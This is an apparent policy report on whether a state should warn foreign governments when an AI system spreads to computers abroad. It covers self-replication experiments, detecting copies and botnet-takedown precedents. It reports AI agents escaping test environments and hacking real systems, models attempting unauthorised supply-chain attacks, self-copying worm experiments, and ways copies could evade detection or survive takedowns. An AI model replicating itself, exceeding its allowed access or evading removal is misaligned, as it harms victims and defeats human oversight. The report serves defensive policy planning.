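# When a Spreading AI System Makes It Worth Warning Other States

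## The decision a state faces when an AI system spreads abroad

A spreading AI system is one that is running on, or being copied to, computers its developer does not control. Once such a system reaches another country, the government of the country where it originated has no authority to switch it off there. That government has to decide whether to warn the governments that have this authority.

Suppose a developer calls its government to report that copies of one of its models are running on rented servers in three foreign countries, two of them allies and one a rival. The company's security staff found the copies by tracing an unexplained transfer of data out of their own network. They do not know whether someone stole the model or it copied itself out, and they cannot rule out copies in a fourth country. Someone is paying the rental bills on time, so the firms that own the servers have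 noticed nothing. The developer asks whether it may contact those firms. The official who takes the call must also decide the larger question of whether to tell any foreign government.

Such a call is realistic because some US states already require large AI developers to report incidents to the authorities, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. One state law requires reports within 24 hours for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These reports go to state authorities, and what a national government then tells other countries is a separate question.

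### The terms

A trained AI model's weights are the files of numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so copies of their models run outside their control. This is already public, so a government would have something to disclose only if such a model began to spread by itself.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights from the developer's systems, by people or by the model itself. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Researchers have demonstrated this in controlled tests, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a case in which the copying continued along a chain of machines in different places. A thief who downloads the weights and starts three copies by hand has exfiltrated the model, but the model has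 not replicated itself. The difference matters to the official mainly because of speed. A self-replicating system may add copies overnight, while a thief adds them at a person's pace and is someone the police can look for.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, authorities might still stop stolen weights from spreading further if only a limited group holds them, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. A system that can obtain computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down would be even harder to remove. The paper adds that some such systems might spread widely and remain far from able to cause large-scale harm, so the official should not judge the danger by the number of copies.

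The origin state is the state whose territory or company the system came from. There can be two origin states, for instance when a company based in one country trains its models in another, and either government can then reveal the other's involvement. A host state is any state with copies running on its territory, whether or not its government knows. Disclosure means telling at least one foreign government about the event, privately or publicly. Exposure means other states learn of the event from someone other than the origin state.

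A takedown shuts down the copies and the accounts, servers and addresses they depend on. Somebody must first find the physical machines running the copies, for example by tracing their internet addresses. In the hopeful case that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes, the copies run in a few data centres that authorities can easily find and switch off. In the bad case, they run on many consumer machines or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. As of Tuesday morning, the copies are on rented servers in three countries, which looks like the hopeful case.

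Much of the literature is about "loss of control", a narrower and graver condition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) says the condition begins when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The copies in the hypothetical may meet neither definition. If the rental firms cut them off by evening and no others turn up, the episode was a theft or a scare, but the official cannot know that yet. *AI Loss of Control Risk* also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Corrective measures become ineffective only at level 5, so an official who waited for that level before telling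 anyone would be asking for help too late for those measures to work.

### What changes at the border

If a model misbehaves in a laboratory test and the staff cut its network access before it causes damage outside the building, the government can inspect the site and question the staff. It can also keep the matter quiet for a long time with little risk to anyone abroad.

An AI system with copies in three countries can harm people who have never heard of its developer and whose own government has had no chance to prepare. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* describes how, already in July 2026, an agent powered by two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

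The state also loses some control over the response. It can send officers into a data centre at home, but abroad it needs the help of the host state's authorities or the machines' owners, or it has to break in itself. Gruetzemacher describes the choice as one between coordination and unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty, but leaves geopolitics out of the framework. A state making this decision can't easily do the same, because a rival that finds someone tampering with servers on its soil will see a hacking operation and has no particular reason to believe a later explanation that it was a clean-up.

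Removing the system only from friendly countries may achieve little. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against its containment could leave dormant clones on scattered devices and re-establish itself once the pressure eases. A copy left running in a third country could also re-establish the system, without needing to hide. The amount of work needed abroad varies, though. If one cloud company headquartered in the origin state owns all the servers, a single order at home might be enough.

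Foreigners also have evidence of the spread, which they would not have of an accident in a sealed laboratory. The rental firms have payment records and traffic logs, and anyone can see what the copies do in public. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, September 2026) described volunteers, including an independent German researcher, who were tracking down sites where AI agents had gathered. They had started from a Reuters report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

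### Silence, private warnings and public announcements

The official can recommend silence, a private warning to one state, a warning to a group of states, or a public announcement.

An origin state that stays silent can keep tracing copies, and it can let the developer report the rental accounts to the server firms as ordinary fraud. For a while this keeps every other choice open. But the host states cannot search for copies they do not know about, and the origin state loses the chance to tell them first if someone else does.

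A private warning to one state makes sense when that state hosts most of the copies or is the most likely to misread what it sees. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous weapon malfunctioning in the South China Sea, and the US military wanting to tell its Chinese counterpart that the weapon's behavior is unintended. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, an advanced system from a third country's leading laboratory starts gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act. China is not the origin state in this scenario and may not be a host, so the warning need not come from the origin state. A call may also go unanswered. Ruhl points out that China has ignored crisis lines before, including during the spy balloon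 incident of 2023.

A group warning could go to the three host states together or to an alliance. It lets the takedown begin everywhere at once, which matters if a surviving copy can replace the others, but it also makes a leak more likely. For some origin states, the five English-speaking governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would be an obvious group to warn. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reported that in June 2026 these governments jointly warned that advanced AI would strengthen hackers. That was a public statement about a general danger and named no spreading system.

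A public announcement reaches people whom diplomatic channels don't, such as the server firms, the owners of infected machines, and researchers who could join the search. It also reaches the thief, if there is one, and possibly the system itself.

A state can take these steps one after another, but it cannot take back a warning once another government has heard it. The official might spend the first hours confirming that the copies are real, call the ally that hosts most of them in the afternoon, tell the other two host states the next day, and publish once the servers are off. The research firm Transluce followed a shorter version of this sequence. On Monday 28 September 2026 it told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada, and on the Wednesday it published its findings, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian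 government website, research firm says* (2026). On the Tuesday, Canada's cyber security centre said it had no indication of compromised systems. Two days' notice was enough for Canada to have an answer ready, although the first attempt had taken place four months earlier, on 28 May.

Governments have several reasons to stay silent. Admitting the event reveals to rivals that the developer's defences failed, which may invite sabotage or an attack. The state may lose its position in the AI race if it has to pause work or share technical details. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar fear among institutions that favour stronger safeguards but worry that faster competitors will gain an advantage. Disclosure also damages the state's prestige, and publicity can ruin an investigation. Together, these losses make up the disclosure cost, D, which the origin state bears when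 the event becomes known. A quiet call to one ally may incur only a fraction of D. If others discover that the state hid the event, it suffers an exposure penalty, R, in addition to D.

### What has happened by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government has publicly reported warning another about a spreading AI system. No one has publicly reported a case in which a state concealed a system as it spread across borders beyond its developer's reach, either. Governments may have warned each other privately.

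In the Canadian case, the notice came from Transluce, and OpenAI then gave Canadian officials an initial briefing. Transluce said the tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. The incident in Canada consisted of agents' activity on a website, and nobody found a copy of a model running on a Canadian server.

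The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has come closer to the position of an origin state with an incident to disclose. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute reported 19 such instances across 122 evaluation attempts in a technical report that Willison (2026) quoted on 5 August, about a week after the test ended. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the worst case an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Out-Law News. The institute called this a serious security incident and knew of no real-world harm. This is a somewhat encouraging precedent for candour, but the attempts had failed and the activity was over, so the institute had much less to lose by disclosing it than a government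 whose model is still running in a rival's data centre.

The scenario assumes some abilities that current AI systems lack. Anthropic researchers warned in October that small models, as they improve, could soon form self-replicating worms on insecure household devices, though current systems remain unreliable (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own*, 2026).

Governments have begun to prepare channels for a warning. On 25 September, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as a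 plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries agree on notification procedures before a crisis. Until they do, an official in either capital who had to call the other would have to use the older leaders' and military hotlines.

Researchers have started to work out which AI incidents justify warning other states. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a set of criteria on ten incidents. It rates a Chinese-linked group's use of an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries as "escalate". It gives a lower grade, "alert", to an incident in which an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code.

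### The questions in order

The official on the telephone must answer seven questions. The first answers will be partly guesswork, and the official will have to revise some of them as the search for copies continues. Taking the questions in order still saves time, because an early answer can settle a later question. For example, if the system cannot spread further and the developer can switch it off without help, the official has much less to weigh.

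1. Can the system spread, and how far has it gone?
2. Can the origin state stop it without foreign help?
3. If the state keeps silent, how likely are others to find out?
4. What would exposure cost, beyond what the state would lose by disclosing?
5. What do law and existing agreements already require?
6. Do the expected losses from silence, including the harm that foreign help could have prevented, exceed the cost of disclosure?
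7. Whom should the state warn, and what should it tell them?

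## Finding out whether the system can spread and how far it has gone

The developer can list the copies it has found, but the official also needs to know whether more will appear. The developer can provide part of the answer within the first hour, because it knows how large the weights are, what hardware they need, and how the model performed in any replication tests before its release. The rest of the answer depends on who or what is running the copies, and most of the evidence about that is abroad.

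### What a system needs to keep spreading

To keep spreading, a system needs access to its weights, computers that can run them, a way to pay for those computers or break into them, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. If it lacks even one of these, it will eventually stop spreading.

Access to the weights is the hardest requirement for a model that customers reach only over the internet. Such a model has no access to its own files, so it would have to break into its developer's storage before it could copy itself. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a copy can download them from a public library. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past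 the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Somebody who wanted to launch a spreading system could start from a model like this without stealing the weights.

A model's size determines which computers can run it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some of the most advanced models may have more than five trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and models of that size have to run in data centres. If the model in the hypothetical is one of these, the search can begin with the firms that rent out large groups of specialised chips. A small model could run on many more computers. Anthropic's October warning about household devices came from Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a 26-billion-parameter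 version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, to test whether such hardware could hold a useful model.

It worked, but very slowly. The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), so a short paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes. The site also reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected over two million devices at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. That is a modest amount of computing power for such an alarming number of copies. An official who hears that a small model is on a million devices should therefore ask what those devices can do together before judging the danger, although removing the copies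 would be a huge job whatever the answer.

A system can get computers by renting them or breaking into them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in renting, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power. In the hypothetical, the bills for the three rented servers are being paid on time, which suggests a human thief, but a capable model might also be able to open an account and pay for it.

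Survival after discovery is the requirement with the least evidence. The same models struggled when AISI asked them to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. Most other experiments end when the new copy starts working, before anyone tries to remove it.

### What the replication tests have shown

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in nine of ten. Neither was among the strongest models of the time. The trials showed that the models could install copies of themselves, but did not test whether they could break into another computer to do so.

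AISI's RepliBench tests cover more of the process but break it into separate tasks. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. A model can do well on separate tasks and still fail to combine them, and AISI judged that current models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had seen no model try to replicate itself without being told to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

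Those results cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. They are also becoming relevant to models that anyone can download, because AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, tested whether an AI agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of itself there. The researchers set up vulnerable web servers, gave the agent one instruction, and counted a success only if the new copy responded to requests. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs, or 19%. It refused in another 77 runs,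 so its success rate over all 124 was 7%. For an official worried about a determined attacker, the 19% figure is the better guide to the larger model, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away.

Closed models improved quickly on the same test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33%. The researchers had these models install the larger Qwen model, so none of them was copying itself, and their own weights stayed on their developers' servers.

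Palisade's researchers also ran the experiment across borders. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. The model broke into the American machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

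It was one successful chain, and the laboratory figures suggest that most attempts fail. When the researchers measured the larger Qwen model one step at a time, its success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. But an unmonitored system can try again, so a low success rate mostly delays the spread.

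A team led from the University of Toronto has built a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, around a freely downloadable AI model. It ran only in an isolated virtual environment, Scientific American reported. The worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 37%. The team had supplied ready-made tools for the copying, which probably explains the high success rate at that stage. Palisade's agents had no such tools, and most of the larger Qwen model's runs failed after breaking in but before finding the files to copy.

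In an Anthropic experiment published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm of this kind could work without data-centre hardware. They built a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, placed a worm on one of them, and gave it the task of finding the others and setting up a working AI model on each. Nolan reported that GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 adds that it reached seven in the fifth. The model it was installing had eight billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2, and could not yet have done the same work itself.

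Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that the researchers tried. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes, and their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which is now close.

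### How far the results carry over to real networks

Some security specialists think these experiments were too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's testing software had launched the AI programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as writing, "The experiment was engineered to succeed." Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

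Palisade's servers were easy targets too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that each had a single weakness, had none of the defences a company would normally have, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet it would have to find a server that is reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, and they think finding one would probably be the main bottleneck.

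Both teams have a partial answer. Kurtzer is right that nobody has demonstrated household worms, but Zhou and Freeman had not claimed otherwise. They call their own evaluations simplified and present the worms as a forecast. Palisade's researchers reply that models are getting better at breaking into computers anyway, and that their own contribution is about what happens after a break-in. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but officials still can't use the results to estimate how fast a system would find new machines in the real world, because Palisade did not test that at scale.

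Sceptics also argue that copying a model should attract attention, because the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Palisade's researchers reply that AI companies and their customers routinely move files that large, and that their agents varied how they made the transfer from one run to the next. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. Their reply is convincing for a data centre full of AI work, but in an ordinary office the same transfer should stand out if anyone is monitoring the network. A model small enough for television boxes would be harder to notice, because less data would be transferred and hardly anyone monitors a television's traffic.

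On balance, the tests make a short, unattended spread across poorly defended machines believable, but they do not show that any current system could keep spreading for weeks against people trying to stop it. The official in the hypothetical has some reason to worry more than the sceptics do, because the sceptics' strongest objections concern how a system would get out and find its first machines, and copies of this one are already running in three countries.

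### Stolen weights, self-replication and agents acting from home

A report of "our AI on foreign computers" can describe any of three different events, and the host state needs a different warning for each.

If people are running stolen weights, the danger depends on who they are, what they want the model for and whom they might pass it to. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. The warning then resembles a request for police help. The host state should preserve the rental firm's records before shutting down the servers and avoid alerting the thief, who may have another copy on a disk at home.

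If the system is spreading by itself, arresting whoever launched it will not stop it. To search for unreported copies, the host state needs to know what a copy looks like, what kinds of machine it can use and how quickly the system has been spreading. Secrecy also matters less, unless the system can follow the response and adapt to it. Leaving the technical signs out of a warning to protect an investigation would be a mistake in this case.

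An agent can also act abroad without copying its weights there. It runs on its developer's servers and sends commands to foreign computers, as a human hacker would. The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and AISI appear to have been of this kind, as was one at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the test environment was connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Since there are no copies to find, a developer can end such an incident by switching off the agent. The warning is mainly for the victims, who need to know which systems the agent entered and what it changed.

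Stopping the agent may not end the danger, because it can leave something behind. In tests, Palisade had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 break into machines and install another company's model on them, and those copies needed nothing further from the agent that installed them. A supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will later install, can also outlast the agent. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission in simulations more often than the company's previous models. Before telling another government that the danger is over, the official should ask the developer whether the agent installed or altered anything.

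Investigators can find out fairly easily whether the system's weights have left the developer's servers. An agent that still runs on those servers has to keep exchanging messages with them to act elsewhere, and its activity stops when the developer cuts the connection. A copy running somewhere else needs its own powerful chips, or a great many weak ones, and continues after the connection is cut.

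Telling a thief from a self-replicating system is harder. People log in, make typing errors and sleep, so a server that sets up new copies at all hours with no human logins suggests self-replication. Seizing one machine may also help. In Palisade's four-country chain, each copy passed the original instructions to the next, and a file containing such instructions could show whether a person started the process and what they wanted.

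### Which records reveal copies abroad

No single organisation can see the whole spread. The developer can see data leaving its network but usually not what happened to it afterwards. A firm that rents out chips can see a customer using expensive ones but has no reason to suspect the customer of running a stolen model. The table lists the main records an official could ask for.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
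|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of data leaving the developer's network | The developer | When the weights left, how much data went, and the first address it reached | The first address may only be a relay |
| Cloud accounts | Rental firms, often abroad | Which machines the customer used, and since when | The customer's identity may be false |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Links between accounts in different countries | Regular payments look like ordinary business |
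| Traffic between networks | Internet providers, intelligence agencies | Large transfers from a known copy to an unknown machine | AI companies make similar transfers every day |
| Use of chips and newly started AI software | Rental firms, owners of the machines | That somebody is running a large model | Many customers do so legitimately |
| Victims' reports | Companies, police, national cyber security centres | Harm in countries where nobody had searched | They often come late and may not mention AI |

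The developer's logs are the quickest evidence to get, and they help limit the estimate of how many copies of the weights left its systems. If the weights take up 800 gigabytes and the logs show two terabytes of unexplained outgoing data, at most two complete copies left directly, unless someone compressed the files first. The total number of copies could be much higher, because whoever received the files could duplicate them as often as they liked.

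The official traces those later copies by working from one known machine to the next. The rental firm's account records lead to a payment card, the card may lead to accounts at other firms, and traffic from the known servers may reveal a transfer to a fourth country. At each step, the official has to consider who may see the request. A court order or a discreet call may be enough if the rental firm is based in the origin state, but asking a foreign company about a particular customer can tip off the company and, through it, the host government. An origin state that has not yet decided whether to disclose should therefore start with its own companies and intelligence agencies, and accept that its first findings will be incomplete.

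Investigators who find a suspicious server still need to establish whether it holds this model. If they can read the files, they can compare the files' digital fingerprint with that of the developer's originals, and a match shows that the model is there. Compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch does not rule it out. In that case, the developer can run the same prompts on the suspect copy and the original and compare the answers. This gives weaker evidence, but it may be the only evidence available.

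### Stating the finding as a range

The official's superiors will want to know how many copies of the system exist. The number found is only a minimum, and it depends heavily on how hard people have looked. They can estimate how many they have missed by comparing the results of two separate searches, as epidemiologists do to estimate undetected cases of disease.

Suppose a search of cloud accounts finds 10 copies and a search of network traffic finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. Investigators have found 14 different copies. The traffic search caught 4 of the 10 copies that the account search had found, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all copies, and it caught 8, there are about 20 in total:

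estimated total = (10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20

With such small numbers, a reasonable range is from the 14 copies already found to nearly 30. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every copy is about equally easy to find. A copy on a hidden network that neither search can reach violates the second assumption, so the true number may well be higher than the estimate. If the two searches had no copies in common, the formula would give no estimate, which would suggest that most of the copies may still be unknown.

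Besides the range, the finding needs a confidence level. Intelligence analysts distinguish between how likely something is and how good their evidence for it is, and the same distinction is useful here. An official might think it fairly unlikely that there are copies in a fourth country and still have low confidence in that judgement, because nobody has searched there. By Tuesday afternoon, the finding in the hypothetical might read as follows:

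- Copies are running on at least 14 servers in three countries. Confidence is high, because the developer has matched the files on several of them and the rest belong to the same accounts.
- The total is probably between 14 and 30. Confidence is low, because both searches covered only rented servers.
- People are probably doing the copying. Confidence is moderate, because every new server so far has followed a human login, but investigators have examined only two machines.
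- There is no evidence of copies in a fourth country. Confidence is low, because the search there covered the customers of one cloud company.

The finding should also include the time at which it was true. If the system is copying itself in an hour or less, a count of the copies could be out of date before the meeting ends. The official should be especially careful when reporting "no evidence of copies", because a foreign government may well take it as an assurance and stop looking.

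## Judging whether the state can stop it without foreign help

The origin state may be able to shut down some of the copies itself, even though all 14 servers on which investigators have found them are abroad. Suppose that ten are in foreign data centres owned by a cloud company based in the origin state, and that local firms own the other four. The official may be able to get the ten switched off today without speaking to any foreign government. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the remaining copies could replace the ones that were shut down.

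### What the state can order at home

The developer is the easiest party to reach, and if the system is an agent running on the developer's own servers, a single order to shut it down is enough. If the weights are elsewhere, the developer can't delete them from other people's computers, but it can fix the security gap that let them out, cancel any passwords that would let the copies back into its network, and tell investigators how the model tends to behave.

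A cloud company can usually switch off a customer's server from headquarters, even if the data centre is abroad. The state's legal power to order this is less clear. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even when they store it in another country, but it does not cover shutting down servers, and the host country's law may protect the customer. The company may not need an order, however, because someone who rents a server to run a stolen model has almost certainly broken the contract, which lets the company close the account itself. The official should first ask the company to preserve the server's contents, because closing the account may erase them.

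Domain registries keep the lists of internet names under endings such as .com or .fr. If the copies receive instructions through a named website, the registry can make that name stop working worldwide. An American court can order this for .com because an American company, VeriSign, runs the registry. The court has no such power over other countries' registries, and copies that use numerical internet addresses do not need a name.

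Payment firms can freeze the card or account that pays for the servers. A freeze affects servers in every country, but it works slowly because a server rented until the end of the month keeps running until then. The thief may also have a second card, and a freeze does not stop copies on hijacked machines, which the thief uses without paying.

The origin state cannot enforce its orders on foreign soil. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The origin state could make it a crime to run the stolen model anywhere in the world and still have no right to send an officer abroad to unplug the four servers.

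### How quickly the copies come back

Let f be the share of copies that survive a takedown because the state cannot reach them, and T the number of days in which the number of copies doubles. Then:

days until the old number returns = T × log2(1/f)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the surviving share back to the whole. If 25% of the copies survive, two doublings restore the original number, and if each takes two days, the takedown sets the spread back by four days. At the same rate, waiting 14 days allows seven doublings, which multiply the copies by 128, so 20 copies would become 2,560.

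In the hypothetical, switching off the ten servers leaves four of the 14 known copies, or 29%. With a doubling time of two days, there would be 14 again in about three and a half days. But investigators estimated that there are about 20 copies in total. In that case ten would survive, and there would be 20 again in two days. Undiscovered copies therefore weaken a takedown just as much as copies on servers the state can't switch off.

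A state can also keep removing copies after the first strike. Suppose each surviving copy makes one new copy every two days, the same share of new copies lands beyond the state's reach as before, and the state removes the rest before they can copy themselves. If f is 25%, one new copy in four survives, so the number of copies grows by 25% every two days instead of doubling.

| Share out of reach (f) | Old number returns after a single takedown | Old number returns if the state keeps removing new copies |
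|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | about 3 days |
| 25% | 4 days | about 12 days |
| 10% | about 7 days | about 48 days |
| 1% | about 13 days | more than 2 years |

Continued removal achieves a great deal when only a few copies are out of reach, but little when half are. The right-hand column can stop applying if a thief or a capable system notices which servers keep disappearing and stops using them. All the new copies then land out of reach, and the middle column applies again.

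The calculation also assumes that the doubling time, T, stays constant and that there is always another machine to move to. Nobody has measured T for an AI system spreading in the real world. Each copy in Palisade's four-country chain took less than an hour, but most attempts in its laboratory failed. A thief may also want only a few copies.

A large model would run short of hardware first. If each of those 2,560 copies needed a server with eight data-centre chips, they would need more than 20,000 chips in total, and it would be hard to rent or hijack that many in two weeks without attracting attention. The model would also run out of money and badly defended machines. A small model would hit these limits later. The official can reasonably use the formula for the next few days but should treat the 128-fold increase as an upper bound, at least for a model that needs a data centre.

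### Reaching machines that no domestic order covers

For the four servers owned by local firms, the official can ask the firms for help, have someone break into the machines, or ask the host states to act. Police and security companies have tried all three against botnets.

Companies often help without an order. The largest test of this was Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Each infected machine generated a daily list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The attackers needed to register only a few, so the defenders had to block them all. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that a security firm called Support Intelligence began by registering the names at its own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft announced an alliance that included antivirus companies, several registries and ICANN, the organisation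 that coordinates the domain name system. China's national registry, CNNIC, also took part.

Eight days after the announcement, Microsoft received reports of a new version of the worm. It was built to choose from 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. SecurityWeek pointed out that these national registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and are often subject to local law. Some refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello notes that even one day's wait for a court could weaken the response, because the list changed daily. For some registries, the defenders did not have correct contact details for the person who could make the decision.

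Conficker nevertheless suggests that telephoning companies first may work. Most of the companies cooperated, and the members of the alliance believed they had kept the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet. A firm that has rented a server to a thief has its own reasons to close the account. But it cannot search its competitors' servers or arrest the customer, and it may tell its own government about the call.

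Acting without the host state's consent has worked at least once on a large scale. In 2019 the French gendarmerie removed a worm called Retadup from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. NDTV reported that the worm's control server was in the Paris region and that the gendarmerie called the operation a "world-first". The Czech antivirus company Avast had studied the worm and worked with the French and American authorities. SC Media's *Authorities free 850,000 machines from grasp of Retadup worm* reports that they replaced the control server with one that made the worm destroy itself. Avast explained, in a passage published by Dark Reading, that a design flaw let them do this without running extra code on the victims' machines. The operation was less intrusive than it sounds, because the infected computers were the ones that contacted France.

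The FBI used a related method against the PlugX malware (Schneier, 2025, *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*). French intelligence agencies had found a way to make PlugX delete itself. The FBI got into the hackers' control server, retrieved the addresses of infected machines and sent them the deletion command.

Both operations relied on the malware contacting a server for orders, so they offer little guidance on removing an AI system. A model with its own weights can operate without outside instructions. Unless the copies share a control server, the origin state would have to break into the four machines one by one. Doing so might damage other customers' data on the same hardware, and the host states could see the intrusion as an attack. If the copying is automatic, the origin state would also have to find and enter new machines faster than the system did.

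The host states can do most of this openly. They can seize the servers, question the owners, preserve the evidence and compel other companies to search. They can also act on copies that the origin state doesn't know about.

The takedown of GameOver Zeus, a botnet for stealing bank details, shows how a state with a small share of the infected machines can make up for it by cooperating with others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, between 500,000 and one million computers were infected, about a quarter of them in the United States. The botnet was decentralised, with infected machines passing commands to each other, so it is a closer comparison for independent AI copies than Retadup. An American court allowed the FBI to redirect the machines' requests for instructions to a substitute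 server and collect their addresses. The US cyber emergency team then passed the addresses to its counterparts abroad so they could help victims in their own countries.

The American share was even smaller for Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware. The U.S. Department of Justice counted about 1.6 million infected computers, and just over 45,000 of them, or about 3%, appeared to be in the United States. Foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a harmless file. Infected computers everywhere were meant to download that file at their next routine update, so no government had to act on another's territory.

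| Takedown | Who had to cooperate | How long it took | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (from 2008) | Security companies, ICANN and more than 100 domain registries | Less than three weeks to organise the wider blocking, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) | About seven million infected machines in October 2009 |
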